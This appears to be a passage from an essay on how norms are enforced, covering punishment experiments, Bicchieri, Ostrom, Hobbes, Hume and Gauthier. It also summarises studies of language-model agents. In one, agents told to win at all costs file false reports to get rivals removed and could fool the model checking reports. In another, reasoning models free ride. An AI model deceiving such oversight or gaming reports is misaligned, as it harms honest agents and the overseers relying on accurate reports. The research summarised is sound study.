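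Results varied widely around these averages from one version of the game to another. In the second wave, which repeated each version several times, punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Communication was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk may agree on what they expect of one another and avoid punishing arbitrarily or in revenge. Longer games also made punishment more beneficial, but only when players could talk. The cost of a punishment and the damage it did made surprisingly little difference to the predictions.

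Intuition is also a poor guide to where punishment will help. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 other people to predict the earnings in the second wave. The academics did no better than the others, and none of the 553 predicted as accurately as a statistical model based on the first wave. A group that introduces punishment because it looks likely to work should therefore check whether its members end up better off.

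Retaliation can also cancel the benefits of punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, note that earnings often fail to rise when people can punish those who punished them. In their own experiment, punishment had only modest effects, whether individuals decided alone or teams of three talked it over first. This result is compatible with Alsobay and colleagues' findings, because discussion within a team of three differs from communication across the whole group.

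These experiments support premise 5 for some groups and count against it for others. They are a much weaker guide to formal enforcement, where trained officials investigate before they punish and the people they punish usually cannot retaliate. A tax office may be able to enforce a norm that neighbours could not enforce among themselves, though officials can also be corrupt or mistaken.

### Sanctions among AI agents

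Researchers have begun to ask whether sanctions would work on AI agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring and sanctions that would make compliance the best choice for these agents even if training failed to give them the right goals. Whether agents would enforce norms on one another is a separate question.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents running the same language model played 15 rounds of a contribution game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, and could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

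Agents running Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning, gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had given in a similar experiment. Those running o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, gave 5.4 on average, and in 69% of cases they gave 5 or fewer. They often explained that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff. But agents running one version of o3-mini, another reasoning model, never gave so little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

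The agents also enforced cooperation differently from people. People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. In this game, a reward moves one token from the giver to the recipient, while a punishment removes 4 tokens from the group. Rewards can therefore encourage cooperation without reducing the group's total, provided that agents give them only to those who contribute.

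*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied competing agents in three simulations, where they marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services or fished the same lake. The agents were told to follow norms, such as not making deceptive claims, and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest enforcement system, any report removed the reported agent from the competition. Half the agents were well behaved. The researchers made the other half misbehave by instructing them to win at all costs or by training them on unrelated bad examples, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code.

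Many of the misbehaving agents filed false reports against their competitors. Agents trained on bad examples did too, though they had not been trained to misuse the reports. When these agents were in the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misbehaving ones, so it hardly deterred anyone from breaking the norms. In the lake simulation, agents of this kind filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing by others left them with fewer fish, so they gained more from reporting actual offenders.

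It helped to have a small language model check each report before removing anyone, but agents could still file false reports without risk. Removing everyone who filed a false report went too far in the other direction, since honest agents sometimes make mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a reliability score based on its record. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has a score of

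(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When agents report another agent, the system adds up the reporters' scores and investigates once the total reaches 2/3. An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its score is still 12/23, or 0.52. Ye and Steinhardt's best system makes each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, ten false reports count as 165, and the same agent's score is 12/178, or about 0.07. It would then take reports from ten agents with this record to start an investigation.

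Ye and Steinhardt compared five systems, and this one came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of misbehaving agent. It was the safest choice for someone who did not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. They acknowledge that real populations do not divide neatly into good and bad agents, and that a clever agent might learn to fool the model that checks the reports.

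Records and penalties also depend on recognising an offender later. Törnberg points out that people can copy or replace AI agents, or run them under changing identities, which makes sanctions harder to enforce. If an agent that loses its place can return the next day under a new name, the penalty *s* is close to zero however often the system catches it. Törnberg therefore thinks identifiable people or organisations should have to answer for the agents they operate.

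## Influencing choices: expectations, agreement and conscience

A penalty deters only people who can be identified and caught. Influence can also work on people nobody is watching, because it changes what they want to do without changing their options or material payoffs. Travellers tip waiters they will never see again, and strangers return lost wallets. If norms often work like this, premise 5 is easier to satisfy, since a norm that takes little effort to enforce can be worth having even if the improvement is small.

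### Why influence may be better than constraint

In the contribution game, checking all four players every time uses up 40 of the 48 that the group gains from full cooperation. If the players contribute because they promised to, the group keeps all 48 and loses only the time it took to agree.

Influence also makes use of what people know about their own circumstances. A law has to list its exceptions in advance, but a driver who has promised to stay off the link between A and B can still use it when a passenger is having a heart attack, and explain herself afterwards. The weakness is that she can also persuade herself that a less serious reason, such as being late for work, justifies breaking her promise.

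Finally, influence leaves the choice with the agent. A driver who stays off the link because she sees the point of the rule acts on her own judgement, which many people value for its own sake. But influence can be harsh. Mill feared public opinion more than the law in one respect, because it reaches further into the details of people's lives and is harder to escape. If neighbours stop buying from a shopkeeper who breaks a norm, their disapproval costs him money and so becomes a constraint.

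### How expectations can change the game

Bicchieri has worked out in most detail how expectations can guide choices. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she calls a rule a social norm in a population if enough people meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of a certain kind.
2. They prefer to follow it in those situations, provided that they believe two things. One is that enough other people follow it (an *empirical expectation*). The other is that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and may be willing to punish them if they don't (a *normative expectation*).

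People differ in how many others they consider enough and in why others' expectations influence them. Some fear punishment, some want to please, and some think that what others expect of them is reasonable. Bicchieri argues that a norm can survive among strangers who cannot observe one another only if enough people follow it because they find the expectations reasonable.

Suppose a player in the contribution game accepts a norm of giving. Keeping her money would bother her as much as losing 30 if the other three gave everything, but not at all if nobody else gave.

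| Her choice | The others give everything | The others give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Give everything | 32 | 8 |
| Give nothing, without the norm | 44 | 20 |
| Give nothing, if she accepts the norm | 44 − 30 = 14 | 20 |

Without the norm, she does best to give nothing whether or not the others give, but with it she does best to give if they give and to keep her money if they don't. If all four players feel this way, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem with two equilibria. Either everyone gives, which all four prefer, or nobody does.

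Her choice then depends on how confident she is in the others. Suppose she thinks that they will all give with probability *p* and will otherwise all give nothing. Giving is worth 32*p* + 8(1 − *p*) to her and keeping is worth 14*p* + 20(1 − *p*), so she gives if *p* is above 0.4. If breaking the norm bothered her only half as much, she would need to be 80% confident. A weakly held norm can therefore survive where people trust one another, but it collapses quickly once they begin to doubt that others will give.

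This fits Piper's remark that a norm dissolves a prisoner's dilemma rather than solving it. Bicchieri herself says that a social norm is never an equilibrium of the original game. The game changes only for those who accept the norm. Anyone else still gets 44 by free riding, and players who discover a free rider may stop giving too. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, explains the familiar decline of contributions in repeated experiments in this way. People cooperate by default at first and stop when it turns out to be expensive.

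Few people calculate whether to follow a norm. Bicchieri thinks that we mostly follow norms automatically, once something in a situation brings them to mind. She contrasts posters along the Italian coast that ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea with Swedish appeals that refer to "our" environment. A well-chosen reminder may cost almost nothing, but it is hard to predict which reminder will work where.

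Expectations can also be wrong. In the early 1970s, a researcher asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. People can keep following a norm that most of them dislike if each believes that the others support it. Telling them what their neighbours really think might be enough to end the norm. Expectations can support bad norms as well as good ones, so people's willingness to follow a norm does not show that it benefits them.

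### Conscience and accountability

The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that norms shape what people want, not only what they expect. In his theory, children absorb their society's values from parents and others close to them, until they want to conform and feel guilty or ashamed at the thought of breaking a norm. Economists say that such a person costs little to govern, because her conscience is always present and no one has to be paid to watch her.

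The evidence counts against three implications of Parsons's view as a general account of norms: that norms change slowly, that people do what they believe to be right, and that it matters little to them whether others conform. Attitudes to smoking in public changed within a few years. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to these businesses, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, but later studies also found weak links between beliefs and conduct, even for honesty, which most people learn as children. Warner and DeFleur reported in 1969 that people's willingness to discriminate depended mainly on what they thought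 society expected, rather than on what they thought was right.

Bicchieri keeps two parts of the idea. First, she accepts that people internalise some norms so fully that they hardly consider breaking them, such as the norm against hurting someone for no reason. She calls these *moral* norms and holds that commitment to them does not depend on what others do. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues to a club, but "the other soldiers did it" does not excuse murder. Second, she thinks that people internalise social norms in a weaker sense, as habits of thought that spare them the effort of deciding each time. Conscience can therefore support a few basic prohibitions with very little effort, but it is much less reliable for a rule about using the link between A and B.

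Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood offered another account in 2013. In their view, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it, such as judging that people ought to follow it, and a significant proportion know this. The purpose of norms is to make people accountable to one another. Members can praise those who follow the principle, blame those who don't, and ask for an explanation.

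The two accounts differ on whether a rule that everyone secretly dislikes can be a norm. For Bicchieri it can, because what matters is what people believe about one another. Brennan and his co-authors define norms in a way that excludes such a rule, because hardly anyone holds the supporting attitude. When people ignore a good rule, Bicchieri's account suggests showing them that others follow it, while the accountability account suggests giving people occasions to ask one another for reasons, as when a committee publishes who attended its meetings. Accountability may also explain why expectations motivate people. Someone who accepts that others are entitled to an explanation has a reason to avoid conduct she could not explain.

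Critics have questioned whether an account of norms should start from expectations. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects to defining norms by individuals' attitudes, and Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, would start from the psychological mechanisms by which people acquire norms and pass them on. Premise 5 depends more on whether changing people's expectations changes what they do, which experiments can test.

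### What others do and what they approve of

Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao separated the two kinds of expectation in *Do the Right Thing* (2009). They used the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to split money with another, who has to accept the result. Before deciding, some dictators learned whether most people in an earlier session had been generous or selfish. Others learned what most earlier participants had said one ought to do. Still others received both kinds of information, which conflicted in some cases.

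When the messages did not conflict, both kinds of message affected what dictators expected and how much they gave. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about what others had done made a significant difference. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have simply internalised fairness, since other people's selfishness would then not affect them. It fits Bicchieri's account better, because a conditional follower needs both expectations to follow a norm, and the conflicting messages undermined one of them.

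The study is limited because a dictator's payoff does not depend on what other dictators do, and nobody can ask for an explanation of a single anonymous decision. Still, it suggests that a campaign should not combine an appeal to duty with news that most people ignore that duty. If a town announces that 60% of residents dodge the bus fare, it may persuade the other 40% that paying is foolish.

### Talk with and without penalties

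Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Game theory partly supports this for selfish players, since free riding still gains them 12 after they promise to give. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested the claim in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that, like the herders' pasture, paid well until too many people used it. Some groups could talk face to face, some could pay to fine one another, and some could do both.

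The table shows how much of the greatest possible extra income from the resource the groups obtained on average.

| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fines and the cost of imposing them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

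Talk alone more than doubled the groups' gains, though nobody was bound by what they said. Fines alone left people worse off than no norm once the researchers counted what the fines had cost. Groups that discussed the problem and then chose to adopt fines did best. They agreed on how much each member should invest and rarely had to punish anyone. There were only a few of these groups, and since they chose to have fines, they may have been more cooperative to begin with. But the much larger study by Alsobay and colleagues also found that punishment was more likely to help where players could communicate.

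Talk could increase cooperation by making people feel that they belong to a group, or by letting them make promises and learn what others intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the second explanation, citing Bicchieri and Azi Lev-On's finding that talk does not increase cooperation unless people can discuss relevant matters. Ten minutes of friendly conversation about football should create some fellow feeling, but it leaves each player as unsure as before about whether the others will give. Discussing whether to give can raise *p* in the earlier calculation from below 0.4 to above it.

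### Ostrom's fisheries and irrigation systems

Laboratory groups last an hour or two, but the communities Ostrom studied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) had shared a resource for years, and sometimes for centuries. One was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had fought over the best spots. In the 1970s, after years of trial and error, they settled on a rotation. Each September, they list the fishing spots and draw lots for them. The spots are far enough apart that one boat's nets do not block the fish from the next. Each boat moves one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day until May. This gives every boat a turn at the best spots as the fish migrate along the coast.

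The rotation depends on local knowledge that no official in the capital had. It also makes enforcement easy. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will arrive early and notice an intruder, and the others will take his side because they want their own turns protected. Farmers who irrigate from the canals around Valencia in Spain also take turns, and whoever is next waits nearby and sees whether the previous farmer stops on time. Nobody in either place needs a special reason to watch, so second-order free riding hardly arises.

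Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with ones that had failed, and found that the lasting ones tended to share eight features, which she called *design principles*:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more.
- Most of those affected by the rules can help to change them.
- The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to them.
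- Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.
- There is a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise at several levels.

Most of these principles help people to form reliable expectations and to see the rules as their own, but the list also includes monitoring and penalties. A small first penalty does an offender little harm. It mainly shows him that others have noticed, and it reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones complying. Ostrom's evidence therefore supports influence backed by some constraint.

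Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported overall. Ostrom and her colleagues also found that farmer-run irrigation systems in Nepal generally delivered water more fairly and produced more food than government systems, which often had better engineering. These comparisons don't rule out that communities with more trust both adopt good rules and maintain their canals. But they do refute the view that users of a commons need a ruler or private property to avoid ruining it.

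### When a fine replaces a norm

Adding a penalty can make people comply less with a norm that already influences them. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, but did not change at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, parents continued to come late as often as they had while it was in force.

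One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. The worked example shows how this could happen. A player who accepts the norm of giving gets 32 by giving and 14 by free riding on the others. If a fine of 5 makes her think of free riding as a service with a price, she no longer loses 30 to a guilty conscience, and free riding gets her 44 − 5 = 39. The fine would have to be at least 12 to make free riding no better for her than giving.

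Gneezy and Rustichini considered another explanation. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and may have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the 10-shekel fine that the worst consequence was small. Either way, a weak penalty can be worse than none, and withdrawing it may not undo the damage.

Later evidence is mixed. Some Norwegian hospitals fined municipalities that were slow to find places for patients who were ready to leave, and Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients stayed longer where the fines applied. But Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found in 2012 that customers of a video-rental chain were less likely to be late again if they had recently paid a late fee. Shops had always charged late fees, so there was less goodwill for the fee to displace. Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge for plastic bags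 in 2002, after a campaign about litter, and bag use fell by more than 90%. The economist Samuel Bowles contrasts this with Haifa, where the centres introduced the fine with little explanation. A penalty can apparently strengthen a norm when people see it as expressing the norm, and weaken it when they see it as a price.

### Expectations and talk among language-model agents

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues ran similar experiments on agents built from large language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months. The fish that remain after each month's catch double in number, up to a limit. Most groups destroyed their resource, and even the best model of the time preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Talking helped the agents, as it helps people, and those that could not talk overused the resource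 by about a fifth more. Groups also lasted longer when the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

Agents that cannot talk still overuse shared resources. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw electricity from a reserve that refilled fastest when it was half full. The agents preserved the reserve as long as their total demand was no more than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they asked for too much from the start, and the reserve fell below half full within five to seven rounds. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved it if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents acted as if they valued the future much less than that.

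*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that larger groups did worse in simulations. Three models were instructed to write some selfish strategies for collective-action games and some that served the group. Simulated users then copied the choices of those who earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and most of the possible gains were lost. In one of the games, every unit given returned two units, divided equally among the group. A giver therefore lost 0.5 per unit in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. This is the effect of group size that Olson described. The agents were anonymous and could not communicate, so they lacked most of what sustains norms among people.

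Agents may cooperate because they are imitating one another or because training has made it a habit, rather than because they are following a norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) therefore asked agents after each round of a contribution game what they thought was typical and what they thought was acceptable. Twelve agents played in groups of four, with the same return of 1.6 per unit as in the game above. Asking these questions raised contributions by between 0.58 and 1.39 out of 10, depending on the model. Agents that gave less than they called acceptable also tended to give more in the next round, closing about a fifth of the gap on average.

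This only partly resembles Bicchieri's account. The agents saw their earlier answers before they chose again, so they may have been trying to be consistent. They also reported what they themselves considered acceptable, not what they believed others considered acceptable. Their contributions moved slightly more towards what they called acceptable than towards what they called typical, whereas Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators followed what others did when the two conflicted. Discussion made the agents' answers more alike, but it did not reliably raise contributions once they were answering these questions. The large benefit of discussion among people may therefore not extend to agents in general.

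Models differ more sharply from people when the stakes change. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six agents 40 units each and asked them to fill a common pool with 120 over ten rounds. If they fell short, they lost everything they had left with probability *p*. Giving a fair share of 20 leaves each agent with 20, while giving nothing leaves each with 40(1 − *p*) on average, so filling the pool is worthwhile for the group only if *p* is above one half. Groups of people mostly reach the target when the risk is high. Four of the five models gave about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five gave something even when there was no risk. Several correctly identified which choice would leave them with more, yet gave the same amount. This cooperation doesn't depend on expectations or incentives, so it is closer to a habit than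 to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Such a habit is useful in some situations but wasteful in others, such as this game when the risk is low.

Ostrom's principle that users should help make the rules has had one direct test. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents who shared a fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of runs in which the community lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75.0%, though Rehm made enough comparisons that this could be due to chance. When the lake could not feed all five, making laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed to expel a member and then voted the proposal down. In a separate test, they approved the same law in 8% of votes when the ballot showed at once whom it would expel, and in 55% when the expulsion would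 come later.

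## Whether each agent has reason to comply

Someone who faces no penalty and doesn't care what others expect can still ask why they should comply with a norm, even one they think is good. Pointing out that everyone gains from the norm doesn't answer the question. In the contribution game, all four players do better if everyone gives than if nobody does, but no player chooses between those two outcomes. When the other three give, the fourth chooses only whether to join them, and she gains 12 by not giving.

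### The Foole and the sensible knave

Hobbes gave this challenge to a character he called the Foole, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (Standard Ebooks). The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is injustice. But he thinks reason tells each person to pursue their own good, so he doubts that injustice is always against reason. His strongest example is a gain so large that it puts a man beyond other people's power, as when an heir kills his father, the king, and takes the crown.

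Hobbes limited his reply to covenants where the other side has already done its part or where some power can enforce them. He argued first that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee. Someone who does what will probably destroy him acts unreasonably, even if luck saves him. Second, nobody in a state of war can survive without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a society only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. Hobbes added that a rebel who tries to seize a crown cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he succeeds, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

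In the concluding section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a less ambitious character, the "sensible knave". The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, and cheats only when he can gain a lot without noticeably damaging society. Hume thought that every virtue plainly benefits the person who has it, with the possible exception of justice.

Hume admitted that anyone who thought the knave's reasoning needed an answer would be hard to satisfy. He pointed out that honest people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit could outweigh, and that happiness depends heavily on peace of mind and a clear conscience. Knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation also tend to give in to some larger temptation and lose everyone's trust. Even those who are never caught have given up a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

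Most of this gives a reason to comply only to people who already have the feelings Hume describes. A knave without those feelings still gains by cheating, and he is unlikely to miss a good character he never valued.

### Prudence

Hobbes's point about allies and Hume's about temptation both appeal to prudence. The argument assumes that people often discover cheats and then stop dealing with them, and that the cooperation a cheat would lose is worth more than the gain from cheating. Suppose someone gains 12 by cheating, but would lose future dealings worth 120 if discovered. He then benefits on average only if the chance of discovery is below 12/120, or 10%. Bicchieri notes that in a small community it may be better to return favours and pay debts, because nobody will help a person known to be untrustworthy.

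Prudence can also favour a strict rule over judging each case separately. Suppose a knave gains 12 by cheating but loses 120 if he is discovered. If he thinks the chance of discovery is 5%, he expects a net gain of 6. If the chance is really 15%, he loses 6 on average. Someone who often makes this mistake would do better never to cheat. This is a good reply to many actual knaves, who probably judge risks less well than Hume's "sensible knave".

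The argument fails where cheating is safe. Bicchieri expects people to defect when they are anonymous, and a traveller who will never return to a town has no reputation there to protect. Hobbes wrote that whoever breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, but others learn nothing from a breach they don't notice. The argument also fails when the gain is large enough. If cheating gained 200, losing dealings worth 120 would not deter even someone who was certain to be caught. Hobbes's reply about rebellion depends on the odds of success, so it gives a rebel with good odds no reason to comply, unless others would soon follow his example and overthrow him.

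### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tried to answer the Foole even in cases where keeping an agreement is worse for the person who keeps it. He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for himself. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a fair arrangement that benefits everyone, provided that she expects the others to do theirs. She gives up chances to exploit people but can cooperate with others like her, who refuse to deal with known cheats. This works only if people can tell which disposition someone has. Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions with some accuracy but not perfectly.

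Suppose that people meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. The result depends on three quantities:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator, while he sees what she is and exploits her.

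Everyone gets 1 when there is no cooperation. A constrained maximiser gains 1 whenever she cooperates with another and loses 1 whenever someone exploits her, so on average she gets

1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2 whenever he exploits someone, so on average he gets

1 + 2*rq*.

The constrained maximiser therefore does better if *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, which means that

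*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out Gauthier's own version of this calculation. The table shows some results when *p* is 0.8.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | Chance of being exploited by a cheat (*q*) | Constrained maximiser's average | Straightforward maximiser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
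| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

When half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be deceived by a cheat. That ratio must be more than six if they make up only a fifth of the population.

The argument thus depends on how well people can tell whether others are trustworthy. A clever knave would try to seem trustworthy without being so, which would raise *q*. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to do this reliably. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* observes that Gauthier supported this claim with informal speculation about what people are like. The claim is more plausible for old friends than for strangers who trade online.

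Whether constraint pays also depends on what other people are like, and Gauthier accepted that it would not pay in a world of Fooles. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the reasoning may apply only to one rational person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, nobody can take *r* as given. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, each person does better to become a constrained maximiser if more than a third of the others will, and a straightforward maximiser if fewer will. Choosing a disposition is then an assurance problem, like the one facing Hume's two neighbours, and universal cheating is one of its equilibria.

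### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Even if agents do better by being disposed to constrain themselves, it may not be rational to act on that disposition. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagined two people on a desert island who can each read the other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so it is rational for her to acquire that disposition. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Parfit thought it would be irrational for her to ignore this threat, since they would both die, even though she would be acting on a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

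Gauthier at first accepted that she should ignore the threat. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had earlier saved her life. Acquiring it would then have made her life go better on the whole, so under Gauthier's revised view she would still have to ignore the threat and die for a coconut.

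Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that an agent's disposition to keep promises be in her interests when she acts on it, but then he could no longer show that it is always rational to keep a promise. Being trustworthy helps people when others are deciding whether to make agreements with them, but it may be a burden by the time they have to keep their side. Someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to break it.

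This is a convincing objection to the claim that self-interest makes every act of keeping faith rational. But Parfit agreed that people can have self-interested reasons to acquire dispositions that will sometimes make them act against their own interests. Parents who cared only about their daughter's success might still bring her up to be honest, knowing that honesty would occasionally leave her worse off.

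According to Hurley's review of Gauthier's collected essays, *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier came to reject the idea that an action is rational only if it is the agent's best response to what others do. He thought instead that rational people would aim together at a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. He also compared morality to friendship, whose benefits people get only if they act out of friendship, without checking what each favour brings them. A knave could accept this about friendship and still ask why he should treat the tax office the same way. On Gauthier's later view, the knave's standard of rationality is mistaken, but this does not show that honesty is rational by that standard.

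### Morality as a way to settle the conflict

Kurt Baier, in *The Moral Point of View* (1958), argued that moral rules exist to override self-interest in cases where everyone would benefit if everyone set it aside. The rules could not do this if self-interest took precedence over them. Everyone is better off in a world where people treat moral reasons as superior to self-interest than in one where they all follow self-interest. Baier concluded that moral reasons really are superior.

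J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) takes a similar view of the purpose of morality. In one of its examples, two soldiers hold neighbouring posts against an attack. They are more likely to survive if both stay than if both run, but each improves his own chances by running, whatever the other does. Both would gain if someone chained them to their posts. A tradition of military honour can work like a chain, and each soldier has reason to want it to bind them both.

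Baier's argument compares a world where everyone is moral with a world where nobody is, so it doesn't show that each agent has reason to comply. The knave also prefers the world where everyone is moral. But he would like it even better if everyone except him were moral, and he wants to know why he shouldn't be the exception. Mackie thought the argument showed why almost everyone should want some system of morality to exist, but he conceded that it didn't show why a person shouldn't profit from the system while evading it.

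Evolution doesn't show that each agent has reason to comply either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding reports that several philosophers think the function of morality is to make mutually beneficial cooperation possible, because natural selection favoured people disposed to cooperate. But selection can also favour some cheating, since a cheat can do well among cooperators. And we can know why we have a feeling without knowing whether to act on it. Fear, for example, may have evolved to keep people safe, but that is no reason to run from a harmless spider.

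### Fair play

Another reply, the *principle of fair play*, appeals to fairness rather than to the cheat's own interests. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls added that a person is bound only if the arrangement is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of the opportunities it offers.

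Robert Nozick's 1974 objection shows why the second condition matters. He imagined neighbours who set up a public-address system to entertain the street and ask each resident to run it for a day. A resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts from her window, but never asked for them, seems to do nothing wrong if she refuses. Nozick also imagined people who throw books into houses and then demand payment. If such demands are unfair, receiving a benefit is not enough to create a debt.

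Rawls's version avoids these examples, but it excludes many important norms, such as those that provide clean air or national defence, which nobody can decline. Defenders of Hart reply with the case of a village that needs a fence to keep out tigers, where everyone has to help gather wood. The villagers cannot decline the protection any more than the resident can decline the music. But the protection is worth more to each of them than the work, they share the work fairly, and there is no way to protect only those who volunteer. Someone who refuses to help seems to treat the others unfairly, whereas the neighbours with the loudspeakers could have provided their entertainment only to those who wanted it.

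In Cullity's view, free riding in such cases is wrong because the free rider takes a privilege that he relies on others not to take. This objection doesn't depend on harm. Suppose that on the rush-hour road, 3,999 drivers obey the rule against using the link and one breaks it. He saves about 25 minutes and adds a hundredth of a minute to each of 2,000 other trips, or 20 minutes in total, so his cheating slightly reduces the total travel time. The other drivers can still object that he gave himself a permit they all would have liked. They would have no such complaint if he had won it in a fair lottery.

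On this account, a person's duty depends on what others are doing. If nobody gives to the common pool, a player who gives nothing is not free riding, and the others cannot complain that she is being unfair. Fair play can therefore help to maintain a norm but gives people little reason to start one. The duty may also not be enough to justify force. The villagers could build the fence without the man who refuses, and simply think badly of him. They would have to show that the fence is important and that they are unlikely to build it without penalties to justify imposing them. Critics add that a state may not be the right kind of joint enterprise to create this duty, and that some citizens may lose more from it than they gain.

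The appeal to fair play comes closest to what people ordinarily mean when they say that someone ought to do his share. But the knave may agree that he is being unfair and not care. He may have no reason to comply if reasons must connect with something the agent cares about, whereas he has one if unfairness counts against an act regardless of what the agent cares about. Philosophers disagree about which view of reasons is right, and further facts about norms would not settle the question.

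### Asking what we should do

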